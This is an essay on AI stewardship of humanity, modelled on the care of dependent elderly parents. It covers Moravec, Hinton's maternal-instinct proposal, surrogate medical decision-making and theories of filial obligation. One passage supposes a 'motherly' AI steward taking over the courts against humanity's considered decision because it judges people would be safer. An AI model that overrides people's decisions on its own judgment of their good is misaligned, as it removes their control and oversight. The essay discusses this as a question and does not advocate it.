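# Caring for Dependent Elderly Parents as a Model for AI Stewardship of Humanity

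## The elderly-parent model and the terms it uses

In the elderly-parent model, advanced artificial intelligence might one day be to humanity what a grown child is to an ageing, dependent parent. For example, a couple raises a daughter. Fifty years later, she drives the car and holds the bank password, and her parents rely on her to get to the doctor.

Three things about that family matter for the model. The parents made their daughter, the balance of power between them and her has reversed over her lifetime, and they now depend on her, so they can't easily go elsewhere if she cares for them badly. The comparison changes a good deal if any one of these is missing. For instance, a powerful stranger who rescues a village has power and dependants, but the villagers did not make him.

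A steward is an AI in the daughter's position, one that manages humanity's affairs and has more power than humanity. No such AI exists yet, but people have long looked after their parents, and philosophers, lawyers and doctors have argued in detail about how to do it. If the comparison holds, some of that work might apply to AI stewards.

### Robots as children, robots as mothers

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known description of this family in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In the prologue he called intelligent machines the children of our minds. He thought humans would profit from their work for a time, but sooner or later the machines would "seek their own fortunes while we, their aged parents, silently fade away". Shortly before those lines, he described the machines of the 1980s as infants that still needed "the parental care and hovering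 attention of any newborn" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s Mind Children*). Within a century, he expected, they would grow up to match humans and then pass them.

Moravec expected humanity's robot children to leave home. Rasmus, in a review of *Mind Children*, described progeny who go on exploring the cosmos even after the stars have cooled. The aged parents in the book's prologue have no caregiver. Moravec does not seem to have expected hostility. The headline of a 1995 *Wired* piece about him, recorded in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, ends with the claim that the robots will love us, though they could love us and still leave.

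In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) worried that humans would miss out. He imagined them living for aeons and spending the time "staring stupidly" at machines that explain their discoveries in baby-talk. He proposed that humans join in as full players. He first considered genetic engineering but thought it inadequate, because protein is a poor material for life in space and neurons are slow. In that discussion, he never asks how the machines ought to treat human parents who stay as they are.

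The elderly-parent model keeps Moravec's comparison of humans and robots to parent and child, but changes the ending so that the child stays and takes charge. Moravec did give one reason why the parent might come to need the child. In a later essay, *The Universal Robot*, he predicted that robots would make more and more autonomous decisions and develop purposes of their own, while also becoming indispensable. He argued that human minds evolved for a stone-age life, and that people have kept up with the complexity of the last ten thousand years only through inventions such as schooling, written records and the division of labour. People can become dependent in this way without any decline in their abilities, because the world becomes too complex for them to manage alone.

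Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, compares humans to babies rather than elderly parents. Since his keynote at the Ai4 conference in August 2025, he has proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" so that it cares for humans as a mother cares for her baby. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) traces the idea from that keynote to his Gödel Lecture in Vienna in 2026. When someone asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he answered "Not really". He added that he currently saw no other way for people to coexist with a superintelligent AI that has intentions of its own: "We have to make it care about us more than it cares about itself."

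*What are good analogies for the relationship humanity should have with a superintelligence?*, a LessWrong essay, similarly proposes that a superintelligence should act like a good parent, letting humanity make small mistakes safely and removing supports as humanity becomes more competent. The essay acknowledges that these roles may seem reversed, since humanity made AI, but argues that casting AI as the child makes humanity's replacement seem inevitable. This objection is fair against Moravec's model of fading parents, but weaker against a model in which the child stays to look after them, because looking after someone is not the same as replacing them. It still has some force there, because a model based on old age leads people to expect decline, and nobody has shown that humanity is declining.

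### The baby and the old man

Hinton's baby and the elderly parent are both weak and need a much stronger carer, but their pasts and futures differ.

A mother can overrule her infant many times a day on the understanding that she will stop as the child gains abilities, and that the adult it becomes will take over. An elderly parent may be losing abilities, so a carer who takes over his decisions can't count on handing them back. Unlike an infant, the parent also has earlier considered wishes. He has had decades to form opinions on surgery, religion and where he would like to live, and has told people about them, written some down and arranged his life around others.

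Balogh's own work illustrates care with no past wishes to consider. Balogh, who works at Semmelweis University in Hungary, argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, and must learn to care from a "mother" network that later goes away. The training takes place in a small simulated world where a few people, at first Anna and Béla, get thirsty and ask for water, each with a deadline. The water may be clean or poisoned. The learning network can bring water, swap bad water for clean, or do a task that earns it a reward. Balogh sets the grades for outcomes before training: 1 for relief or no harm, 0.2 for a request that runs out of time, and 0 for poisoning. The network then learns to score each action by the harm it may lead to, including later harm. If any action scores at least one half, a veto removes all actions that score below one half, however much reward they would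 bring. Otherwise, only the highest-scoring actions remain.

The protection worked in the experiments, where the networks did no avoidable harm across 486 episodes, but Balogh offers no guarantee for any world not specified in advance. The simulated people's limited role is relevant to the elderly-parent model. They contribute only a bodily state and a present request, and the designer decided beforehand what counts as harming them. No simulated person had told the network years earlier, while thinking clearly, that she might one day ask for water and that it should not bring her any.

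A carer can get by with roughly this information when looking after a real baby, but not an old man, because he may have given such an instruction.

### Deciding for someone who no longer can

Suppose Tomas, an eighty-three-year-old retired ship's engineer, has a bulge in the main artery of his abdomen that could burst and kill him. A surgeon offers to repair it, but Tomas refuses. His brother had this kind of operation and spent his last four months in hospital, and Tomas would rather take his chances at home. His daughter Ingrid thinks he is being stubborn.

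She may be right, but a capable man's refusal counts even if it is foolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a rough consensus in medical ethics that physicians must defer to patients' own decisions about their care so long as the patients have enough mental capacity to make them.

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who loses the ability to make very complex medical decisions may still make simpler everyday ones perfectly well. Three years later Tomas has dementia. He can't remember the surgeon's explanation long enough to compare the risk of the artery bursting with the risk of the operation, so he lacks capacity for that choice. He can still decide that he wants fish for lunch and that his chair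 should stay by the window, and Ingrid isn't entitled to make those choices for him just because he can't make the one about the operation.

For the operation, though, somebody else, called the surrogate, has to decide, and here that is Ingrid. Tomas may have prepared for this with an advance directive, meaning instructions a person gives while capable, for use after losing capacity. Some directives only name the surrogate, while others, often called living wills, contain instructions for what the surrogate should do. Under the orthodox view in law and medical ethics, Ingrid then has a fixed order of things to try.

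1. If there is a directive that covers the case, she follows it.
2. If there isn't, she uses substituted judgment, which means deciding as Tomas would have decided in the present circumstances if he still had capacity.
3. If she knows too little about his wishes and values to do that, she decides by his best interests, meaning what is good for him.

If Tomas wrote, while he was well, that he wanted no major surgery once he had dementia, Ingrid refuses it on his behalf. Precedent autonomy is the idea that the decision he made while capable still has authority over how people treat him now.

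If Tomas had written nothing, substituted judgment would require Ingrid to work out what he would choose now, which may differ from his old "no". He objected to months in hospital. If surgeons can now repair his artery through a small cut in the groin and send him home in a few days, his reason for refusing has mostly gone, and if Ingrid knows her father well, she might conclude that he would accept. But she is reconstructing a choice he never made, so she could easily get it wrong or mistake her own opinion for his.

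Last, suppose that Tomas has outlived everyone who knew him and a court appoints a stranger to decide for him. The stranger has no way to reconstruct what Tomas would have chosen and falls back on his best interests. In practice this has usually meant general goods like comfort, freedom from pain and the restoration of abilities, or whatever a reasonable person would want. The stranger would probably choose the operation, unless the anaesthetic is likely to make Tomas's confusion much worse. In principle, the best-interests standard can be more personal, since a large part of what is good for a person is getting what that person values. It came to be seen as impersonal because surrogates mostly used it when they knew nothing about the patient.

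So the same man might get no operation under his directive and an operation under either of the other standards. The ranking of the standards determines whether he has surgery, and it rests on the claim that autonomy outranks beneficence, the principle of doing people good. The argument is that if doctors should respect a capable patient's choice over their own view of his good, they should keep doing so after he loses capacity to dementia, by following the choice he made or working out the one he would have made.

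That argument is weakest when it applies wishes formed before the dementia to the person living with it. The law first developed directives and substituted judgment for conditions such as the persistent vegetative state, in which the patient has no present wants that could conflict with the old ones. But Tomas is awake and may be enjoying his chair by the window far more than he ever expected to, and the orthodox order does not consider that enjoyment separately.

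When the same order is applied to a six-week-old baby who needs heart surgery, only the best-interests standard can be used. The baby could not have made a directive, and substituted judgment fails because the baby has never been capable of a decision that a surrogate could reconstruct. The case of an older child is less clear. A girl too young to weigh a treatment may still care intensely about dancing, and a good surrogate will try to see the options from her side. Even then, the surrogate isn't respecting her autonomy in the usual sense, because she has never had any. The surrogate can set aside something she values if pursuing it would ruin everything else she values.

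This is why past wishes are the central problem of the elderly-parent model and hardly arise in Hinton's. A mother has only her baby's best interests to go on. On the orthodox view, the carer of an elderly parent turns to best interests only when nothing the parent said gives any more guidance. Stewards that followed these two approaches could disagree about important decisions. For example, people might have decided, after long argument and while they still ran their own affairs, that only humans should judge criminal trials, and the steward might have good evidence that everyone would be safer and happier if it took over the courts. A motherly steward would have a strong reason to take over, while a steward in Ingrid's position would have to start from the decision people made.

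The AI may also have no right to decide at all, because the order of standards applies only to someone who lacks capacity. At eighty-three, Tomas knew far less about arteries than his surgeon did, but he was still capable of deciding, so the decision was his. For humanity to lose capacity as Tomas later did, it would take more than an AI knowing more than people do. It would perhaps take what the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls enfeeblement, in which people lose the skills to run their civilisation because machines do the work.

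Directives, substituted judgment and best interests are standards for what good care consists of. Why the carer owes that care is a separate question, and answering one question does little to answer the other. A paid nurse could apply the three standards to Tomas better than his daughter Ingrid does, even though Tomas raised Ingrid and not the nurse. Ingrid could also owe her father a great deal and still override his directive because she can't bear to lose him.

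Hinton's proposal addresses a separate question, how to get a machine to want to care. Balogh proves a small theorem that if a learner's goal and learning rule ignore what happens to the other person, it ends up behaving the same way whichever outcomes count as harm. Concern for that person therefore has to come from outside the learner's own goal. A builder who installed this concern would give the machine a motive to care, but not yet a duty. Ingrid may love Tomas and still wonder, on the fourth night without sleep, why his care falls to her and not to the neighbour. The oldest answer is that he once cared for her in the same way.

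## Debt and gratitude as grounds for caring for a parent

When Ingrid was three months old, Tomas carried her around the flat at four in the morning, and over the next eighteen years he paid for her food, shoes and school trips. It seems natural to say that it is now her turn to care for him. Philosophers use the term filial obligations for what grown children owe their parents because they are their parents. It is surprisingly hard to explain how Tomas's care could have created such an obligation.

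Ingrid never asked for Tomas's care, and at three months old she could not have refused it. He chose to become a parent, but she did not choose to become his daughter. He also had a duty to provide much of that care, since a father who doesn't feed his baby does something seriously wrong. Brynn Welch (2012), in *Why You Should Be Nice To Your Parents*, compares this with paying taxes. Taxpayers and the state owe each other no thanks for the money and services they exchange. If Tomas only did his duty, it is unclear why Ingrid should owe him anything for it.

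People sometimes acquire duties they never chose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation* gives the example of someone who happens to be the only person in a position to save a toddler drowning in a shallow pond, and who plainly must do so. But neither the rescuer nor the toddler chose that situation, whereas parents start their relationship with a child, who may later have to take on duties because of it.

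### Repaying what the parents spent

On the debt account, Ingrid owes Tomas the money, time and energy he spent raising her, unless he forgives the debt. He could have used them for something else, so he has less than he would have had without her, and she has to make up the difference.

The size of this debt depends only on what Tomas put into raising Ingrid. Suppose, counting money alone, that raising her cost him $150,000 in today's prices, and that he now needs a nursing home at $75,000 a year. After paying the fees for two years, she would have repaid her debt and could stop with a clear conscience, although he would need the home as much as before. If he had a large pension and excellent health instead, she would still owe him the $150,000.

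Welch uses Warren Buffett as an example of a parent who needs nothing, and the encyclopedia entry uses unnamed multibillionaires. The parents pay $200,000 for their child's education. On the debt account, the child owes them that amount, though they would hardly notice losing it or getting it back. If she becomes a badly paid teacher and can't repay them, she has defaulted like any other borrower. It would be more natural to expect her to ring on their birthdays, take an interest in them and keep her salary.

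On this account, the debt also doesn't depend on why the parents spent the money or how they have behaved since. Welch points out that parents who spent a fortune on beauty pageants because they wanted to be on television could be owed as much as parents who spent the same on tutors. A daughter whose parents disowned her for studying philosophy would still have to pay them back in full.

Critics of the account usually object that the child never agreed to a loan. They compare the parent to a creditor who forces money on a stranger and demands repayment some sixteen years later. Welch agrees that such a demand would be absurd, but argues that a person can owe money for something he didn't request, even if the provider was obliged to provide it. A man who collapses at work and wakes up in hospital still has to pay the bill, although he never asked for treatment and the hospital had a duty to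 treat him.

The hospital example does show that much, but it is of little help to Tomas. A hospital that charges its patients has a duty to treat them, but not to do so for free. A parent, though, presumably has a duty to feed the child for free, and a father who billed his daughter for her upbringing when she turned eighteen would seem to have misunderstood that duty. Norman Daniels, whom Welch quotes, holds more generally that receiving a good from someone who has a duty to provide it creates no obligation to return it.

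A defender of the debt account could limit it to benefits that the child accepts on the understanding that she will repay them. Ingrid would then owe nothing for her baby food. But if she moved home at twenty-six with no money and borrowed $2,000 from Tomas, she would have to pay it back, even if they had since stopped speaking. That is surely correct, but she would owe a colleague for the same reason, so her obligation doesn't depend on Tomas being her father. Welch concludes that the revised account is really about promises. The original version has a similar fault, because it would put a traveller in debt to a stranger who hands her a tissue at the airport.

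Limiting a child's debt to the investments that benefited her doesn't help much. Parents can't control whether piano lessons will benefit her, so what she owes would depend largely on luck. She might even owe her parents for a benefit they gave her by accident.

In 1987 Jan Narveson proposed a version based on investment rather than a loan. As Welch reports it, children should repay their parents because everyone gains if raising children is a sensible investment. Parents who can expect something back have more reason to put effort into their children. Children who agree that their upbringing did them good should therefore make sure their parents benefit in turn, at least enough to make the parents' efforts "non-irrational".

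Narveson's version avoids the question of what a baby can accept. But Chenyang Li and Raymond Belliotti object that it makes the duty depend on whether the child thinks his upbringing did him good, and a child who would rather not fulfill the duty may convince himself that it didn't.

Narveson's account also seems to give the wrong answer when parenthood goes well. If Tomas loved raising Ingrid, doing so was rational even before she repaid him anything, and she might owe him nothing more. A father who hated it would have a larger claim. And the reason Narveson gives is an odd one for Ingrid to act on. She gets up at night because Tomas is calling, and it hardly matters to her whether this encourages other couples to invest in their own children.

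### Owing thanks

Welch says she knows of nobody who has defended the plain debt account. Confucius, Aristotle and Aquinas all described what children owe as a debt, but on her reading they meant things like gratitude and respect, not repayment of a loan. According to the blog post *Filial obligations* (2015), Aquinas had in mind a moral debt, which is looser than a legal one. In his book *Parents and Children* (1982), Jeffrey Blustein suggests that people who talk of owing in this context confuse gratitude with indebtedness.

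On the gratitude account, Ingrid owes Tomas gratitude because he was good to her, so long as showing it supports the respect between them. Welch put this account together from articles on gratitude in general by Fred Berger (1975) and Claudia Card (1988). Xu's *Adult Childrenʼs Filial Obligations to Their Parents* (2025) defends a gratitude account at book length.

Gratitude of this kind involves a person who is grateful, a person they are grateful to, and something they are grateful for. Welch, who was writing in Wisconsin, could be pleased that winter there lasts seven months instead of eight, but she has nobody to be grateful to unless someone is responsible for the shorter winter.

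Gratitude is also a response to benevolence, meaning that the giver wanted to benefit the other person for that person's sake. If a friend runs an errand for Ingrid only so that she will have to run one for him later, she may feel grateful, but she doesn't owe him gratitude. A friend who tries to help her and fails may still deserve her thanks. Daniel Hausman raised an uncomfortable consequence of this with Welch, which is that a patient would seem to owe gratitude to an incompetent doctor who needlessly amputates his leg with the best intentions.

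A benefactor has no right to gratitude, even from someone who owes it to her. Card writes, "Being obligated does not imply that others are free to pull strings." If a stranger risks her life to pull a man out of a river and he walks off without a word, she can fairly feel that he has treated her badly, and onlookers can think him appallingly selfish, but none of them may force him to be grateful.

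The terms of gratitude are informal. Sometimes a "thank you" is enough, sometimes gratitude takes a real sacrifice, and what it takes can change as the relationship changes. The obligation may also never end. Card compares owing gratitude to looking after something that another person has deposited with you. Repaying a loan ends the borrower's obligation to the lender, but someone who holds a deposit must keep it safe for as long as the owner leaves it there. Ingrid holds her father's good will in this way. An obligation with no end date need not be heavy, though. The man from the river may never be able to thank the stranger enough, but thanking her and continuing to treat her kindly could still be sufficient.

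All this makes unrequested care much less puzzling. Blustein argues that we can owe gratitude for benefits we received but never accepted, including some that only the giver regarded as benefits at the time. Ingrid may have hated the dentist at six and still owe Tomas gratitude at forty for taking her. Card adds that a giver who disregards another person's unwillingness to become obligated shows a lack of respect, and may be generous but isn't benevolent in Card's sense. This qualification doesn't apply to the care of a baby, who has no view on becoming obligated. But if Tomas had paid off Ingrid's mortgage when she was an adult, after she begged him not to, she might owe him no gratitude for it.

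The account can also explain gratitude for benefits that parents were obliged to provide. Tomas had a duty to feed his daughter, but he probably got up at four in the morning because she was crying and he loved her, not because it was his duty. Since gratitude is a response to his motive, she can owe it to him even though he was obliged to feed her.

This reply works well for loving parents but less well for cold ones. Xu still counts the objection from parental duty among the main challenges to the gratitude account, along with the question of whether life itself is a benefit. If a father did everything a parent should for years, but only because he believed he had to, then on a strict reading his daughter owes him nothing, which seems harsh. Blustein's discussion makes it easier to say that she owes him something, because Blustein also considers how valuable the benefits were and how much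 the parent sacrificed. But Welch notes that this does not fit well with Blustein's emphasis on motive.

Berger discusses parents with worse motives than duty. He takes examples from fiction in which parents secure every advantage they can for a child to keep up the family's social position. The child may get an excellent education and feel grateful for it, but she owes her parents no gratitude, because they acted for their own benefit. On the plain debt account, she would still owe them for what they spent on her schooling.

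Berger seems right about parents who are purely selfish, though there can't be many of them. A father might pay for medical school partly because he thinks his daughter will make a good doctor and partly because he wants to impress the neighbours. Welch accepts that parents' motives are often mixed and hard to identify. A daughter deciding whether to pay for her father's care would have to guess his motives from thirty years ago, and she has a financial interest in concluding that he was selfish.

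Berger also limits what gratitude can require. He calls it "pathological" for someone to devote their life to satisfying a benefactor's whims. He thinks a benefactor who uses past help to control another person's life denies that person the independence due to a moral agent. So gratitude can never require people to give up their autonomy, by which he means broad control over their own lives. Those early mornings don't entitle Tomas to choose Ingrid's husband or career.

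It is less clear whether this limit protects her from having to move back to the town where he lives. Welch thinks filial obligations can restrict choices such as where to live or which hobby to take up without infringing anyone's autonomy. Much of the burden on carers comes from restrictions on choices about as important as these, so Berger's limit may protect Ingrid from much less than it first appears to.

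### Would a card be enough?

Simon Keller, who defends a rival theory, thinks gratitude is the wrong kind of reason for looking after a parent. He imagines someone who stays with their mother during a difficult medical procedure. If they have a duty to be there, he argues, it is because she needs or wants them, not because she will take their presence as a sign of gratitude. Any such duty holds even if she is losing her mental powers and can't connect their care for her now with her care for them in the past.

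Welch replies that on the gratitude account the parent doesn't have to understand anything. People can be grateful to the dead, and a scholarship winner can show gratitude to an anonymous donor by not wasting the money. Ingrid can likewise express gratitude to Tomas by sitting with him after he has forgotten that he raised her. This reply is convincing about dementia, but less so about why Ingrid should sit with him. Welch suggests that a visit expresses gratitude because the parent needs it, but then his need seems to be much of the reason to visit.

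Keller also objects that people owe more gratitude to those who sacrificed more. If two friends help someone move house, and one enjoys it while the other is miserable, the miserable one seems to have earned more thanks. By the same reasoning, Ingrid would owe Tomas less if he found her easy to bring up. Keller finds it odd that a father should be owed less care in old age because he enjoyed being a father.

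Welch replies by returning to Berger's account of what gratitude is for. The grateful person recognises that someone acted in order to benefit her, and that he matters in his own right and not merely as a source of benefits. On this view, recognition doesn't come in degrees, so a child who was easy to raise doesn't owe less. This reply is probably too simple. A swimmer in trouble surely owes more to a stranger who nearly drowned saving her than to one who threw her a rope from the pier. Welch herself allows that the content of the obligation might differ if showing genuine gratitude took a comparable sacrifice. Keller's conclusion about Tomas still doesn't follow, because a father can enjoy bringing up his daughter and give up a great deal to do it.

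Keller's other objection, reported by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that gratitude is too easily satisfied. A card or some flowers are enough thanks for most kind acts, and nobody expects more afterward. Filial obligations last for years, and flowers would not be adequate thanks for an entire upbringing.

According to the encyclopedia entry, Welch thinks Keller misread the account or read it uncharitably. This is not an independent judgment, since Welch apparently wrote the entry herself. But Berger and Card do provide material for a reply to Keller. Card compared gratitude to a deposit to explain how it can continue indefinitely, and Berger wrote that for parents "a handshake or kiss on the cheek normally will not do". A thank-you card is enough for a dinner host, who gave up one evening, but not for Tomas, who gave up much more.

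Berger admits, though, that it is very hard, and perhaps impossible in the abstract, to say what would be appropriate. For Welch this is the serious problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks the account survives Keller's objections but doesn't answer people who ask what they owe their ageing parents. The account might require only a feeling, and it isn't obvious that anyone can have a duty to feel something. If it does require action, it doesn't settle whether flowers would be appropriate or whether the child has to pay for expensive medical care.

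Ingrid could show Tomas gratitude by ringing him every Sunday, hiring a night nurse or moving into his spare room, so knowing that she owes him gratitude doesn't help her choose among them. Jane English went further and denied that grown children owe their parents anything. She argued that what they ought to do for their parents comes from friendship instead. Welch keeps gratitude, but in her theory the child shows it by giving the parent something he needs and could get from almost nobody else.

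## Friendship and special goods as grounds for caring for a parent

In *What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?*, first published in 1979, Jane English (1992) argued that grown children owe their parents "nothing". She agreed that children ought to do many things for their parents and objected only to calling these things debts. She used cases like these to explain why. Suppose Max asks his neighbour Nina to take in his post while he is on holiday. If she later asks him to take in hers, he owes it to her. Suppose Nina also mows his lawn that week, without his asking, because they are friends. He ought to mow hers when she goes away, but he wouldn't be paying her back.

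A favour, in English's sense, is a burden that one person bears at another's request, and it creates a debt. Friends mostly don't exchange favours. They give what they can and take what they need, and would start to doubt the friendship if they found the other keeping a tally. English thought that most of what parents do for their children is like Nina's mowing. Parents' sacrifices tend to create love, and the children's duties come from that love.

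The difference between asking for help and accepting it seems too small to determine whether someone owes a debt, as English thinks it does. On her view, if Ingrid asks Tomas for rent money, she is in his debt, but if he notices that she is struggling and offers it, she isn't. A daughter too proud to ask would then owe less than one who asked. Welch reports Chenyang Li's objection that people often do each other favours unasked. If so, much of child-rearing is a favour, and children owe repayment for it.

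English argues that what Ingrid ought to do depends on what she and Tomas each need and can afford, and on how much of their friendship remains. This view handles rich parents well, since being a good friend doesn't require giving money to someone who has plenty. It also implies that the duties end with the friendship.

### Drifting apart

People often drift apart from old friends and will say so without much shame. Keller imagines a grown child who explains in the same way why he doesn't look after his parents, saying that they are great people but things aren't the way they were. This sounds like a poor excuse, and Keller concludes that you are "stuck with your filial duties" in a way that you aren't stuck with duties to friends.

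English accepted that the duties end with the relationship. She even argued, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that repaying parents after that might show a lack of respect for what the relationship was. Her position is consistent, and it is attractive in the case of a woman whose father beat her, but much less so if Ingrid sees that Tomas's health is failing and stops ringing him to avoid having to help.

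Welch defends the friendship account here. If someone drops her best friend because she suspects the friend is about to go through a divorce, she has already failed as a friend. Likewise, Ingrid would not have escaped her obligations by breaking off contact, because doing so would itself violate them.

That leaves open what she owes Tomas next year, when they are no longer in touch. Nicholas Dixon, who defends a modified version of English's account, says that duties of friendship can outlast the friendship, in proportion to how deep it was. If Ingrid stopped caring about someone the day they fell out, it would be fair to ask whether she had ever cared. Dixon allows that these duties may disappear if the friendship ended because of the other person's unforgivable behaviour.

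This is a sensible repair, but it gives up much of English's theory. She held that the duties come from a present relationship, while Dixon lets a past one produce them. Welch thinks the friendship account avoids implausible results only by borrowing from gratitude, which seems about right. But dementia makes the repair hard to do without. Once Tomas can't follow a conversation, it is doubtful that he and Ingrid are still friends, and on English's original account Ingrid might owe him less as he got worse.

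The chapter *Duties to Aging Parents* also keeps the idea of duties within an ongoing relationship but rejects English's claim that children owe only what flows naturally from affection, which may not be much on a bad night.

### Can an unchosen relationship create duties?

Unlike Max and Nina, who chose to be friends, Ingrid did not choose Tomas. If duties of this kind require a choice, English was right to base them on the adult relationship, which Ingrid can maintain or let lapse.

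Siblings are a useful test because they don't choose each other. Hunt, in *What grounds special treatment between siblings?*, argues that siblings ought to treat each other in ways they needn't treat other people. He applies the gratitude, friendship and special goods accounts to siblings and finds that each fails to explain some ordinary judgments about them. If Hunt is right that siblings have such duties, a lack of choice doesn't rule them out. But anyone who doubts that Ingrid owes her father anything just for being her father will probably have the same doubt about her brother.

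Christina Hoff Sommers proposed that the duties come from parents' legitimate expectations, which depend on the roles that a society gives to family members. Welch distrusts this because families now vary so much that it is hard to say what a grown child's role is, and because clear expectations tend to fall on daughters. If everyone in the family expects Ingrid to leave her job and nurse Tomas, and nobody expects it of her brother, that doesn't show that she has the duty and he doesn't.

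Diane Jeske, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, thinks that the fact of parenthood is not a fundamental ground of filial duty. In *Filial duties*, Jeske (2016) calls accounts that take this view "deflationary" and argues that the other sort is implausible. She allows that children may have duties of gratitude, but thinks that their most significant obligations, if any, come from intimacy with their parents. This is close to English's view and has the same consequence for a child who is not close to her parents.

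### Can parents be friends?

Joseph Kupfer objects that Ingrid and Tomas could never be friends in the full sense, however well they got on. Tomas was already an adult with his own values when she was born, whereas she formed hers under his influence. Kupfer thinks this leaves her less autonomous than he is within their relationship, meaning less able to choose on the basis of her own values. The difference persists because she grew up thinking of herself as the one who gives way, and she acquired habits of deference that can lead even a woman of fifty who runs a hospital department to defer to her father on small decisions such as where to park.

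Friends also come to each other as separate people, each with a history the other had no part in. Kupfer says parents and children are too close for that. He thinks this closeness is part of what makes their relationship fulfilling. But a friend who had shaped someone's character and still made most of the decisions would be a bad friend, so he concludes that friendship is the wrong model for a family.

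Dixon and Welch reply that many real friendships are unequal. Someone whose friend uses a wheelchair may do much more of the lifting and fetching, but the two are still friends. So Kupfer has shown only that parents aren't ideal friends, and people have duties to friends who fall short of the ideal.

The reply answers Kupfer but leaves a related problem unsolved. By the time Tomas needs care, much of the power has passed to Ingrid, and he may need an enormous amount of care. Few people think friendship requires paying for even a very good friend's nursing home for six years, even if they can afford it, but many think this about parents. English could say that they are wrong, or that the love between parents and children is usually much deeper than friendship. If she gives the second answer, the comparison with friends no longer helps Ingrid work out how much to do.

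### What only the child can give

Keller starts by denying that the relationship is much like any other. Parents and children, he thinks, can give each other special goods, which are benefits that the parent can get from almost no one but the child, or the child from almost no one but the parent. On his account, a child ought to provide a special good to a parent if three conditions hold:

1. The parent needs it.
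2. The parent has provided special goods to the child, or provides them now.
3. The child is able to provide it.

One of Keller's examples of a special good is a child's company at Christmas. A lonely man may be glad of any company, but a pleasant neighbour is no substitute if he wants his daughter there. Another is having someone who will make large sacrifices to see that you get what you need. Few people have more than three or four such people, and most of them are family.

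Other goods are special in some places and generic in others. Tomas can get good nursing care without Ingrid if the state provides it. If it doesn't, and he can't pay for care himself, she may be the only person who will provide it, which would make nursing care a special good.

Keller's case for the theory is that it fits six beliefs about what children owe. Filial duties, he says, go on indefinitely, and this follows because the three conditions can all hold tomorrow however much Ingrid did today. They don't grow with the parents' sacrifices, and the conditions make no mention of sacrifice. Welch imagines two brothers, a business executive and a starving artist, whose parent needs expensive treatment. The executive can't get out of paying by pointing out that his brother was the difficult child. (Welch suspects that many people would reject Keller's belief here and think that parents who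 gave up more are owed more.)

Keller also thinks children can't easily avoid these duties. Ingrid can't change what Tomas needs, or undo what he gave her, by refusing to pick up the phone. The duties can be very demanding. If he needs expensive care that only she will provide, and she has the money, she has to pay for it. But the duties don't require children to organize their whole lives around them. The artist has no money to give, and Keller's conditions don't require him to retrain as an accountant. This depends on reading "able" narrowly, since a talented artist could perhaps have been an accountant all along.

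The remaining belief is the hardest for Keller to explain. He thinks a child may owe less if the relationship changes, for instance if the parents disown her without good reason. Part of this is easy to explain, since a daughter can't keep in touch with a mother who won't speak to her. But Welch describes a father who disowns his son for getting a B on a maths test and years later needs medical care. The son can still pay for the care, and the father did once give him special goods, so all three conditions hold.

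### The mother with dementia

To deal with such fathers, Keller says that the duties arise within a "reciprocal relationship". Welch considers two things this could mean. If parent and child need only have both benefited at some time, the disowned son still has the duties. If both must go on benefiting, he is released from them, but so is another child.

In Welch's example, an elderly woman with dementia lives in a society that leaves care to private citizens. Her wealthy daughter can easily provide it. The mother looked after her when she was young but can no longer contribute anything to the relationship. The daughter may get nothing out of the caring itself, which can be tedious and thankless. If her obligation depended on continuing reciprocity, she would be correct to conclude that she has none, but that conclusion would be remarkably callous.

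The requirement also puts this mother in the same position as the father with the maths test, since neither is contributing. But she stopped because she became ill, whereas he walked out, and surely that difference matters more than what they have in common.

Keller answers that what counts is whether the parents "make a reasonable effort to play their part in the relationship". The mother does what she can, which may be nothing, and the father doesn't. Welch finds this ad hoc, because a relationship made one-sided by dementia is still one-sided. She thinks the real difference is that the father deserves less.

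She is right that "reciprocal" explains nothing here, though this may be a smaller fault than she suggests. Keller could drop the word and require reasonable effort from parents who are capable of it. He would then have to say why effort matters. A natural answer is that it shows how much the parents care about the child, which would bring his view close to one based on gratitude.

Dementia raises another question for Keller, about whether Ingrid has anything special left to give. If Tomas takes her for one of the nurses, her company at Christmas may be worth no more to him than a nurse's. But even if he doesn't know who she is, he still benefits from having someone who will notice a bedsore and make a fuss until the staff treat it. Her vigilance probably matters more once he can't complain for himself.

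Fenton, in *A Complete Special Goods Theory of Filial Obligations*, thinks special goods theories are the most promising, but that they don't explain which goods only the parent-child relationship can provide, or why being able to provide one creates a duty to do so. He answers that goods such as love, purpose and fun have versions that occur only between parents and children, and that the duty is one of beneficence.

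Welch considers a version of the theory that appeals to beneficence, on which being able to meet the parent's need is enough to create the duty, and objects that this is really a theory of charity. It would apply to anyone who needed help, and a son might owe more to a stranger than to his mother if he were better placed to help the stranger. Special goods narrow the duty, since only Ingrid can give Tomas a daughter's love. But if a father left before his daughter was born and now longs to hear from her, she is also the only one who can give him what he wants, and it would be odd if she owed it to him for that reason.

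### Gratitude for special goods

Welch (2012), in *A Theory of Filial Obligations*, combined the two accounts she had criticised. Gratitude explains why Ingrid owes Tomas something, and special goods explain what. On this theory, a child has an obligation of gratitude to provide a special good if four conditions hold:

1. The parent needs it.
2. The child can put herself in a position to provide it.
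3. The parent has provided special goods to the child, or provides them now.
4. Showing gratitude in this way would not undermine the mutual respect that moral relationships need.

The daughter of the woman with dementia clearly has to help, since her mother's illness doesn't take away the past care or their respect for each other. Another mother raised her children but walked out on them when they were teenagers, knowing how much it would hurt them. She gave them special goods too, but they no longer have obligations to her because mutual respect is missing. Those obligations could return if the respect did.

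However, the respect condition may exclude too many parents. On Welch's theory, a child owes no gratitude to a parent who raised her expecting repayment. Claudia Card pointed out to Welch, in connection with English's essay, that parents have historically had children with this expectation. A farmer who counted on his sons to feed him in old age may also have loved them, and it seems harsh to say they owe him no gratitude because he expected their support.

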